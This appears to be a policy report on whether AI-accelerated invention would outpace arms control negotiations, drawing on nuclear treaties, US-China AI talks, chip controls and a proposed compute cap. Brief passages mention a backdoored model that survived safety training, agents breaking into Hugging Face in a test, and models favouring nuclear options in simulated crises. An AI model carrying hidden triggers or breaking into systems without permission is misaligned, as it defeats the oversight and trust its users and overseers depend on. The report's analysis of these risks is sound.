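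START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, took nine years to negotiate. Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, but his administration did not open talks until June 1982, partly because his officials disagreed about what to ask for. The Soviet walkout then stopped the talks for more than a year. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the main limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side. The treaty that Gorbachev and George Bush signed in July 1991 set the same limits.

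Until September 1989, almost three years after Reykjavik, the Soviet Union refused to sign unless the United States also accepted limits on missile defence. Meanwhile, the negotiators had to decide how many warheads to count for each bomber, what to do about cruise missiles on ships, and how to track missiles that moved by road or rail. The finished treaty and its annexes ran to several hundred pages and provided for about a dozen kinds of inspection.

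The US Senate approved START I by 93 votes to 6 in October 1992. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving its long-range weapons in four countries, and Ukraine was reluctant to give up its share. The treaty entered into force in December 1994, and the parties finished the cuts in December 2001, more than nineteen years after negotiations began.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was slower still. A working group in Geneva took up the subject in 1980, and governments signed the convention in January 1993. In 1984 the United States had proposed letting inspectors into any suspected site at short notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, but the United States then became reluctant to open its own secret sites. Chemical companies worried about trade secrets, so from 1988 governments ran trial inspections at plants in their own countries. The convention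 entered into force in April 1997, after 65 states had ratified it. The United States took until July 2023 to destroy its declared stockpile, because destroying nerve gas safely requires special plants, and people living near proposed sites often objected to them.

Negotiators could have finished both treaties faster, since neither had a deadline and diplomats usually put off concessions when they can. A government might give way sooner if it expected a dangerous technology to arrive within months. But governments failed to agree on controlling the atomic bomb in 1946, even though its danger was plain, and the longest delays in the START talks came from what governments wanted rather than how fast their officials worked.

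### The cuts of 1991

Governments can move much faster if they skip some of the steps. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, but American officials wondered who would control the thousands of small Soviet nuclear weapons spread across several republics. Bush asked his advisers for ideas in early September. On 27 September he announced on television that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and would take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, on 5 October.

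By the following July the Americans had finished their withdrawals, and Russia had announced that all the short-range weapons from the other former Soviet republics were back on its territory. The two countries had withdrawn these weapons, which START I did not cover, in about ten months.

Neither president needed legislative approval, inspections or the other's signature. Bush also kept the planning to a small group, which left little time for anyone to object. It helped that the armed forces no longer had much use for the weapons. A nuclear artillery shell has a range of a few tens of kilometres, and with the Warsaw Pact gone, an American one fired from Germany would have landed in Germany or a newly friendly country.

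The drawbacks of this speed became visible later. In the 2000s, American officials complained that Russia had not kept all its promises about weapons for its ground forces. Russia disagreed, and neither side could prove its case because they had not agreed on inspections. The pledges also had no legal force, so the United States did not have to withdraw from a treaty before announcing plans in 2018 for a new nuclear cruise missile for its navy, a kind of weapon that Bush had removed from American ships.

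The 1991 cuts are good evidence of how fast two governments can act, but weaker evidence of how fast rivals can bargain, because each was giving up weapons it did not much want. The cuts also came only two months after the signing of START I, and Bush and Gorbachev might have trusted each other less without the years of talks that led to that treaty. The ten-day final round of negotiations on the 1963 test ban also relied on earlier work.

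### Thirteen days in October 1962

Leaders who can act without a legislature or a treaty may act too soon. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He and about a dozen advisers spent most of that day discussing whether to bomb the sites alone, bomb airfields and other targets as well, or follow the bombing with an invasion. Kennedy said the United States would certainly take out the missiles.

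Over the next few days the group moved towards a naval blockade, which Kennedy announced on 22 October. The blockade gave Khrushchev a chance to back down, and he did so on 28 October. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Fidel Castro would not let inspectors into Cuba, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships for American aircraft to photograph.

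Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that if the group had had to decide within twenty-four hours, it would have chosen a quite different and far riskier course. He was not a neutral witness, since the book flatters both brothers and the president's secret tapes show that on the first day Robert wondered about finding a pretext to invade. But the tapes support his claim about the effect of a shorter deadline, because they record how strongly the early discussion favoured bombing.

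Later evidence from Soviet sources also supports him. About 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, roughly four times the American intelligence estimate, and they had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that could have been used against an invasion.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's 31-hour version of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy would have had about fifteen hours between his first briefing and his speech announcing the blockade. His brother Robert thought even a full day would have been dangerously short.

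Faster research might not have compressed this particular crisis, though. Ships had to cross the Atlantic and soldiers had to build launch sites, and better science would not have sped up either by much. A crisis over software that spreads by itself could move that fast. More time can also add danger, because it leaves more opportunities for accidents. On 27 October, the twelfth day, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American plane without permission from Moscow, and American ships harassed the submarine with the nuclear torpedo.

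### The hotline

Delivering messages took up some of the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October the American embassy in Moscow received a long letter from Khrushchev that hinted at a settlement. The letter reached Washington in parts that evening, at least eight hours later. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that he sent his coded cables by commercial telegraph and that a messenger collected them by bicycle. By 28 October Khrushchev was in such a hurry that he had his acceptance broadcast by radio.

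In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, which began working at the end of August. It carried typed text rather than speech so that each side could translate carefully and think before replying. The hotline gave leaders more of the available time for deciding, although it did not slow events down. In a 31-hour crisis, an eight-hour delay in delivering one letter would use up about a quarter of the time.

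The hotline between Washington and Moscow was quick to negotiate because it limited nobody's weapons and so needed no inspectors or Senate approval. Lonergan, in War on the Rocks (2026), recounts that Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. It eventually led to risk reduction centres, which opened in both capitals after a 1987 agreement and began handling cyber incidents in 2013. Barack Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

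A hotline helps only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### American and Chinese talks on AI

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and in November the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials had been discussing such a commitment since at least the autumn of 2023, so agreeing on one sentence took over a year. The commitment included no way to verify compliance, and neither government was known to be planning to give up human control.

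The talks resumed under Donald Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) dates the new round to the Beijing summit of May 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington five days later, both sides had agreed to set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue, whose next round was due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

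In those five days the two governments agreed that there should be a channel but did not settle its purpose. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes someone involved on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very tight and that the specifics would have to wait for November. Those specifics included which risks count as major, which incidents a government must report and how soon, and what happens if it does not. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also raised the question of who would be at each end of the channel.

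Some of this work has to happen at home first, because a government can't quickly warn another about an AI incident unless its own companies report it quickly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computer systems in the other country without permission. This kind of break-in has already happened between private companies. During a test in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

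Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. This goes well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024 but is much vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), mentions only guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question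 of whether a person would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that he still expected it that month, and Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Nothing published in the following days seems to confirm that it happened or describe a result. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said before the summit that the Shenzhen meeting itself would advance the dialogue, so the governments could perhaps count that meeting. Either way, two months after the agreement in principle, there was still no public definition of an incident.

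Lonergan's War on the Rocks article argues that these steps are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between them, or include verification or enforcement. Such measures can still prevent a war that neither side wants. Lonergan cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that is said to have nearly started one between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. But a government can easily drop a voluntary measure, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. Talks about such measures can also become an end in themselves.

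The same article gives a reason why faster technology might even slow arms control. Great powers are reluctant to accept any limit on a technology when it is changing quickly and nobody knows how much military advantage it will bring. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow, according to VOA.

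### What AI could do for negotiators

If AI speeds up research, it might speed up diplomacy too, by drafting texts, finding trades, checking compliance, or letting governments compare secrets without revealing them.

Language models can already draft and compare long legal texts in minutes. This should help small delegations most, because they cannot afford many lawyers. But drafting rarely delayed the talks described above. The 2024 pledge, for example, was one sentence long, so there was little text to draft.

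Researchers have tested AI's ability to find trades, though not between states. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private messages, and scored more than twice the human average. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers published experiments in which a language model read the opinions of small groups of British people on divisive political questions and wrote statements that each group as a whole might accept. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time.

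Players of Diplomacy all know the rules and what counts as winning, and the British volunteers gave up nothing by agreeing. In a real negotiation, a government hides how much it would concede, and without that information a mediator can't find the best trade. AI advice could also make a crisis worse. According to research mentioned in War on the Rocks, some language models, including China's DeepSeek, were more inclined than others to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

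Software already helps analysts sort satellite images and tell explosions from earthquakes. Better software would find more in the same data, and might have made a ban on underground nuclear tests possible sooner. Inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter closed sites.

Methods for protecting secrets could matter more, because they would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. Two experiments show that this is partly possible, and neither needed AI. In 2008 about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet in an auction where nobody saw their bids. Each farmer's computer split the bid into pieces that looked like random numbers and sent them to three servers run by different organisations. Together the servers could calculate the market price, but no single server could read a bid.

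In 2016 American physicists tested a way to confirm that two objects are identical without recording what is inside them. They used metal cubes in place of nuclear warheads. In an inspection, the host would load each detector in advance with a count chosen so that adding the neutrons from a real warhead brings every detector to the same total. If the object is real, the totals match, and the inspector learns nothing else about it. The inspector chooses which detectors to use on which object, so a host who loaded them dishonestly would probably get caught.

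These methods work for one precise question, but checking whether a laboratory is secretly working on a forbidden weapon would require judgement about thousands of documents. An AI inspector could in principle read them all inside a sealed building, report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then be erased. The treaty bots that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss would do something similar. No states are known to have tried this.

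Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the AI inspector. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Two rivals might build the inspector together and test it for years, but then they would spend the time saved on inspections establishing trust in it.

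The table applies this to START I.

| Step | When it happened | Where AI might save time | What would still have to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling the American position | January 1981 to June 1982 | Comparing options | Officials deciding whose view prevails |
| Bargaining over the main numbers | June 1982 to October 1986 | Suggesting trades | Leaders who want a deal |
| Details and verification | October 1986 to July 1991 | Drafting, and simulating inspections | Consent to inspectors; the dispute over missile defence |
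| Ratification | July 1991 to December 1994 | Explaining the text to legislators | Votes in several parliaments |
| Carrying out the cuts | December 1994 to December 2001 | Planning and monitoring | Dismantling the missiles |

If AI had made everything between Reykjavik and the signing ten times faster, the time from the first session to entry into force would have fallen from about 12.4 years to 8.1, making the whole process only about 1.5 times as fast. Even that assumed speedup is generous, since the Soviet Union held out over missile defence for almost three of the years between Reykjavik and the signing. If technology had also been moving ten times faster, it would have changed as much in those 8.1 years as it would have in 81 years at its earlier pace. Governments could go much faster only by hurrying or skipping the steps in which people give their consent, as Bush and Gorbachev did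 in 1991.

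## Would faster invention force negotiations at short intervals?

Suppose all four premises hold: technology speeds up greatly, some of what it produces needs international limits, those limits go out of date, and diplomats do not speed up to match. The world would then need new agreements more often, but governments might not negotiate one each time, and the talks might fail.

### Needing an agreement and reaching one

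The world probably needed a limit on missiles with several warheads in 1969, but Nixon would not let his chief negotiator propose one. Governments did negotiate over the atomic bomb in 1946, and over armies and air forces from 1932 to 1934, but reached no agreement. They have also signed agreements that hardly anyone needed yet, such as the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that important and hard-to-reverse decisions would come in rapid succession. A government can make some of these decisions alone, such as how to regulate its own laboratories, so the prediction could come true without any extra treaties.

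Governments would be overworked if they held talks every time a new technology created a need for them. If they rarely did, diplomats might have little work in a year when several dangerous technologies appeared and went without limits. Hiring more negotiators would help with overwork, but not with governments that don't want to negotiate.

### How many talks would be open at once

This report's own calculations from the table of eleven nuclear agreements give a rough idea of the workload. States signed the partial test ban in August 1963 and the comprehensive one in September 1996. That is ten intervals in 33 years, or a new agreement about every 3.3 years. The talks took about 3.5 years on average, from one month for the Threshold Test Ban to nine years for START I.

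The average number of negotiations open at any time is the rate at which they begin multiplied by their average length. On average, one began every 3.3 years and lasted 3.5 years, so about one was open at a time. A direct count gives the same result, since the eleven negotiations lasted a combined 38 years and 38 years passed between the opening of the first and the signing of the last. During about seven of those years no talks were open, and during another seven two were open at once.

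If agreements were needed ten times as often, a new one would be due every four months. Negotiators' workload would then depend on how much faster the talks became.

| Speed of technology | Speed of talks | Time between agreements | Length of talks | Talks open at once | Change during talks, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 1963–1996 | As in 1963–1996 | 3.3 years | 3.5 years | 1 | 3.5 years |
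| Twice as fast | Unchanged | 20 months | 3.5 years | 2 | 7 years |
| Ten times as fast | Unchanged | 4 months | 3.5 years | 10 | 35 years |
| Ten times as fast | Five times as fast | 4 months | 8 months | 2 | 7 years |

Governments could probably run ten negotiations at once if they hired enough people, since they already hold many trade and tax talks in parallel. Verification experts are scarcer, though, and a president can give personal attention to only a few disputes with a rival. Delay is harder to fix than workload, because extra staff would not make any one negotiation much shorter. Each treaty would still arrive after 35 years' worth of change.

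Talks five times as fast, perhaps with AI's help, would reduce the load to two. Twice as much technological change would still happen during each treaty's negotiation as happened while the real treaties were being negotiated.

### Six months of useful life

We can also compare how long an agreement lasts with how long it takes to make. To keep a technology under limits without a break, governments must finish each agreement before the previous one stops fitting. Let *L* be an agreement's useful life at the old pace and *T* its negotiating time at the old pace. If technology moves *a* times as fast and diplomacy *b* times as fast, governments can keep up only if

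*T*/*b* ≤ *L*/*a*

SALT I's freeze on missile launchers had a five-year term and took two and a half years to negotiate. If five years was also its useful life, a tenfold acceleration would reduce that life to six months. If negotiators still took two and a half years and based the limits on the technology that existed when talks began, the agreement would be two years out of date when they signed it. They would have to work at least five times as fast to keep up.

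Even at the actual pace of invention, the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a replacement for the freeze in time. They began the SALT II talks in November 1972, a month after the freeze took effect, and signed the treaty nearly seven years later, 20 months after the freeze had expired. Both governments continued to observe the freeze after it expired.

The five-year term also doesn't show how long the limits suited the technology, because negotiators meant the freeze as a stopgap until they had a fuller treaty. Missiles with several warheads were already undermining the freeze when Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. The ABM Treaty, which they signed on the same day, had no expiry date and lasted thirty years.

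### What the calculation gets wrong

Politics often set the dates of treaties, but the calculation treats every treaty as a response to an invention. The longest gap between signatures ran from June 1979 to December 1987, even though both sides put new missiles into Europe and Reagan started his missile defence programme in those years. Diplomacy stalled because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and later walked out of the talks, and because three Soviet leaders died within two and a half years. START I and START II were then signed only eighteen months apart, when the Cold War was ending and there was no new weapon to explain the short gap.

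Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima. If he is right, crises would have to come ten times as often for agreements to do the same. New technology can cause crises, but even after Hiroshima, the agency took twelve years to establish.

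If technology prompted half of the eleven agreements and politics the other half, and only the technological half came ten times as often, a new agreement would be due about every seven months. About six negotiations would be open at once if talks took as long as before. If technology prompted only a quarter of the agreements, one would be due every year, with three or four negotiations open at once. These shares are guesses, because many of the agreements had both kinds of cause. SALT I, for example, responded to missile defences but also had to wait until the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles.

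One agreement can also cover many inventions. The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for 22 years before its members first changed its lists of chemicals. If chemistry had advanced ten times as fast, the members might have had to change the lists every two years or so, but they could have done that without a new treaty.

Many inventions need no agreement, and some make agreement easier. Faster progress in sensors could make some treaties possible sooner, as reconnaissance satellites did for SALT I.

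The calculation also has errors in the opposite direction, because it covers only nuclear weapons and only talks that ended in a signature. A decade that also brought engineered pathogens and swarms of tiny drones could create new needs for negotiation in several fields at once. Four months is therefore only a rough guide to how often a reason to negotiate might arise, and a poor forecast of how often governments would actually negotiate.

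### Why short agreements might be easier to reach

The third and fourth premises also work against each other. If agreements soon go out of date, governments have less reason to spend years arguing over them. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998).

In the first stage of Fearon's model, two states must choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, so each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Meanwhile, both go without the benefits of an agreement. The second stage begins once one state gives in. Both then have to keep the deal, although each could gain by cheating until the other noticed.

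If the dispute does not end at once, the average wait for an agreement is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

Here *x* − *y* is how much more a state gains each year from its favourite deal than from the other one, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what the two states lose each year without a deal. The discount rate, *r*, measures how much less they care about next year than this one. In Fearon's example the deals differ by 1, each state loses 5, and *r* is 10%, so the average wait is one year. If *r* were 20%, it would be six months. States that care more about the future wait longer, because they expect to live with the result longer.

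The same reasoning applies when the gains from an agreement will end on a known date. The sooner that date, the less a state gains by holding out for better terms. If an agreement's useful life were a tenth as long, and its yearly stakes and costs stayed the same, states would lose about a tenth as much time to holding out. Faster technology would then speed up this part of diplomacy automatically.

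But the yearly stakes might not stay the same. When technology moves ten times as fast, a year's advantage is worth much more. If that raised the value of the better deal tenfold but did not raise the harm from having no deal, negotiators might hold out for as long as before. The argument also applies only to the time spent holding out, not to the time experts need to design inspections or legislatures need to ratify.

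Fearon's evidence is suggestive. Governments quickly agree on brief joint interventions in currency markets, while Russia and Japan have argued for decades over the Kuril Islands, which the winner would expect to keep. He calls these broad comparisons based on a rough measure. He also accepts that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when negotiators can propose any compromise they like, as real negotiators usually can.

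Nuclear treaties don't show the pattern clearly. SALT II was to last about six and a half years, until the end of 1985, and took about as long to negotiate. The Outer Space Treaty had no expiry date but took six months to negotiate. Comparing the two is a weak test, because limits on missiles mattered far more to the American and Soviet governments than a ban on bombs in orbit.

Deadlines might help too. In the trade talks that ended in 1967, governments made the key concessions just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. Two rounds later, they missed a similar deadline three times, and Congress had extended it at least once. A legislature cannot postpone a dangerous invention, but nobody knows exactly when one will arrive, so each side can hope it still has time to hold out.

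### Why promises might be weaker

The less future payoffs count, the easier an agreement is to reach but the harder it is to enforce. In Fearon's model, each state keeps its promise only if the discount rate multiplied by the time needed to detect cheating is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how much a state gains by cheating and how much both sides lose if the deal collapses.

A high chance that an agreement will soon become irrelevant works like a high discount rate. If faster technology made that discount rate ten times as high, states would have to detect cheating ten times as quickly. A limit that works when inspectors take a year to find a violation might then work only if they found it within five weeks. Coe and Vaynman expect closer inspection to prevent some deals because it would also expose more secrets.

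If governments expect an agreement to be unenforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously over it. Fearon expects them to avoid talks, sign something vague, or discuss how to make enforcement possible. He thinks this partly explains why arms control talks achieved so little in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors and satellites could not yet replace them. John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, used those talks mainly to win over public opinion. Technology that changed too quickly could therefore make serious negotiations rarer.

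Dulles had another reason to wait. In June 1955 he wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Governments that each hoped to make the next breakthrough could also see a reason to wait.

Shifts in power also weaken the threat that usually keeps rivals to an agreement, which is that if one side cheats, the other will too. Fearon points out that this threat can fail when a state's actions now change its bargaining power later. Suppose two states pause work on a weapon and one secretly continues for six months. At the old pace, its rival could probably catch up. At ten times that pace, the cheating state would make what used to be five years of progress, and might no longer care whether its rival resumed work.

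### Rules for AI that already change often

Governments and companies have already written detailed rules for AI, and some of these have changed every few months even though invention has not sped up anything like tenfold. The best-known are the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. According to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, Commerce Department officials began writing them in the spring of 2022. They issued the first rule that October and could enforce it before the public comment period ended, partly to prevent buyers from stockpiling chips.

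The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched its A100 in computing power but exchanged data a third more slowly, below the limit. In October 2023 the department issued new limits that covered the A800 and a similar chip, the H800. According to GAO, officials wanted to keep up with the industry and to answer complaints from affected companies.

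Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. Caixin Global (2025) records that the American government required a special licence for it in April 2025. In July Nvidia's chief executive said that deliveries of the unchanged chip would resume after an agreement with the Trump administration.

Officials had also left a gap in the first rules. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that Chinese companies could still buy huge quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need until a December 2024 rule restricted it. In January 2025 the outgoing administration extended the controls to much of the world and to the weights of some models. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the new administration announced that it would withdraw the January rule.

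From October 2022 to July 2025, the American government changed these controls at least seven times, or about every five months. It has changed them since then, including on 16 November 2026.

Changing the aim of a limit can reduce the need to update it. GAO notes that the United States had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, and decided in 2022 to keep as large a lead as possible. Under the old aim, officials had to loosen their limits whenever chips improved. A limit meant to preserve the largest possible lead can stay fixed, and becomes stricter each year relative to the best chips. Officials still have to change it when designers find a way around it.

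### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, an average of one revision about every four months. The first version lasted thirteen months, but the four revisions after version 3.0 came within five months.

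Some of these changes had technical causes. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between full model tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Governments that renegotiated every few months could have the same problem. The company also found that detailed testing methods could become outdated, and replaced some with more general requirements.

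Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 for technical and political reasons. The earlier policy required stricter safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, but tests often could not determine whether it had. Anthropic (2026) explained that laboratory studies in biology took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company also said that governments had acted slowly and that it could not meet some of the highest security standards alone. It therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

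Later versions show how hard it is to define a threshold even when only one company has to agree. In April 2026 and again in July, Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In the July version, Anthropic had to specify that the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research a lot but other causes slow progress by as much.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act took a little over three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, almost as long as the average nuclear treaty took to negotiate. The proposal barely dealt with general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add rules for them while debating the bill.

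The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to apply from August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The bodies writing the technical standards that companies needed had fallen behind, and businesses and some governments had pressed for lighter rules. Slow rulemaking and politics therefore explain the amendment more than any new invention does.

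The table separates the technical reasons for the main changes from the others.

| Rule | Date | Change | Technical reason | Political or other reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | October 2023 | New limits, covering the A800 and H800 | Chips designed to fall below the old limits | Companies' requests for clearer rules |
| US chip controls | December 2024 | Limits on fast memory | AI chips' dependence on it | Rivalry with China |
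| US chip controls | January and May 2025 | Much wider controls, then a decision to withdraw them | Concern about the spread of chips and model weights | Change of president |
| US chip controls | April and July 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, then a promise of renewed sales | A chip designed to fall below the 2023 limits | Agreement with the Trump administration |
| Anthropic's policy | October 2024 | Less frequent tests, more general requirements | Rushed tests and outdated methods | Company's wish for more flexibility |
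| Anthropic's policy | February 2026 | Company plans separate from advice to the industry | Tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold | Slow governments; competitors without similar safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy | April to July 2026 | New wording for thresholds; more outside review | Thresholds that were hard to define | Closer oversight |
| EU AI Act | 2026 | Later dates for high-risk uses | Unfinished technical standards | Pressure for lighter rules |

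Rules often changed for technical reasons, especially where they relied on a number or a test. This supports the third premise as it applies to detailed thresholds. But the quickest reversals, over the H20 and the wider chip controls of January 2025, had political causes, and faster invention would not necessarily make such reversals more frequent.

### Why treaties would change less often

These rules are weak evidence about treaties because the bodies that made them could change them without a rival's consent. The Commerce Department did not need China's agreement to tighten its chip controls. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the scaling policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that oversees the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, adds that the company could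 always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Frequent revision may show only that a rule is easy to change. If a change takes only a board meeting, it makes sense to correct small faults as they appear. Under the square-root calculation given earlier for fixed-term agreements, a rule that takes a hundred times as much effort to change is worth changing only a tenth as often. A rule that a board would revise every four months might therefore last more than three years as a treaty, even if the technology changed just as fast.

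Of these cases, the AI Act is the closest to a treaty, because the EU's member governments and its parliament had to agree on it. It took the longest to write, and its 2026 amendment came about two years after it entered into force. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and European governments are not military rivals. Still, it makes sense that rules change less often when more parties have to consent.

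The need for consent also helps make a treaty useful, since a government gives up a weapon partly because its rival cannot change the limits alone. If the United States had been free to change SALT I's limits every five months, the Soviet Union would have had little reason to sign it.

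## Could one agreement on the pace of AI replace many?

Governments could try to slow whatever is speeding up invention, rather than negotiate over each new weapon. An agreement that held the acceleration factor to two instead of ten would cut the change during a three-year negotiation from thirty years' worth to six.

One agreement on the pace of AI could replace many only if AI is the common cause of the acceleration, its development depends on a scarce resource, and states can verify limits on that resource. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, since few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide.

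An agreement on the pace of AI could replace only the treaties that AI's acceleration of technology made necessary. It would not replace New START, for example, because countries can build more missiles without AI. It would also have to come early, because limiting the training of new models doesn't stop people from using existing ones. If existing models could already do most of a laboratory's research, governments would have to control what people used them for, which is much harder to check than training.

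### A cap on training computation

In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* said that few people had drafted concrete proposals, and offered a draft moratorium based partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out a detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement is meant to prevent AI much smarter than humans, which they think could wipe out humanity, and would slow invention as a side effect.

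Their draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and operations are easier to count.

| Operations used in training | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | About a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance declaration, approval and monitoring | |
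| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions | DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| More than 10²³ in retraining an older model | Banned | |

The ban covers training at scales developers had already reached. By mid-2025, they had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations each. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily.

Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each state would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find these clusters and register their location, type and number. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an undeclared cluster just under the limit would not be much use for training a banned model.

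Before a training run in the middle band, the developer would give inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list.

### Cheating

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Someone evading the agreement might therefore link many small clusters together. The draft bans research into how to do this, but a ban on research is harder to check than a register of chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, which makes this more feasible, but a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers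 could still escape notice.

A government that suspected another of breaking the agreement could request an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. However, the agreement's executive council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, although a refusal would look suspicious and both governments would go on spying. Baruch tried to abolish the veto over punishments in 1946, while this draft gives the two strongest countries a veto over almost everything.

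Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security would be severe here, because foreign inspectors would read training code that companies now guard closely. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but a government that meant to cheat would probably do so at those sites.

### Who could change the cap

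If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would not have to tell anyone. If algorithms improved ten times faster, the same reduction would take five months.

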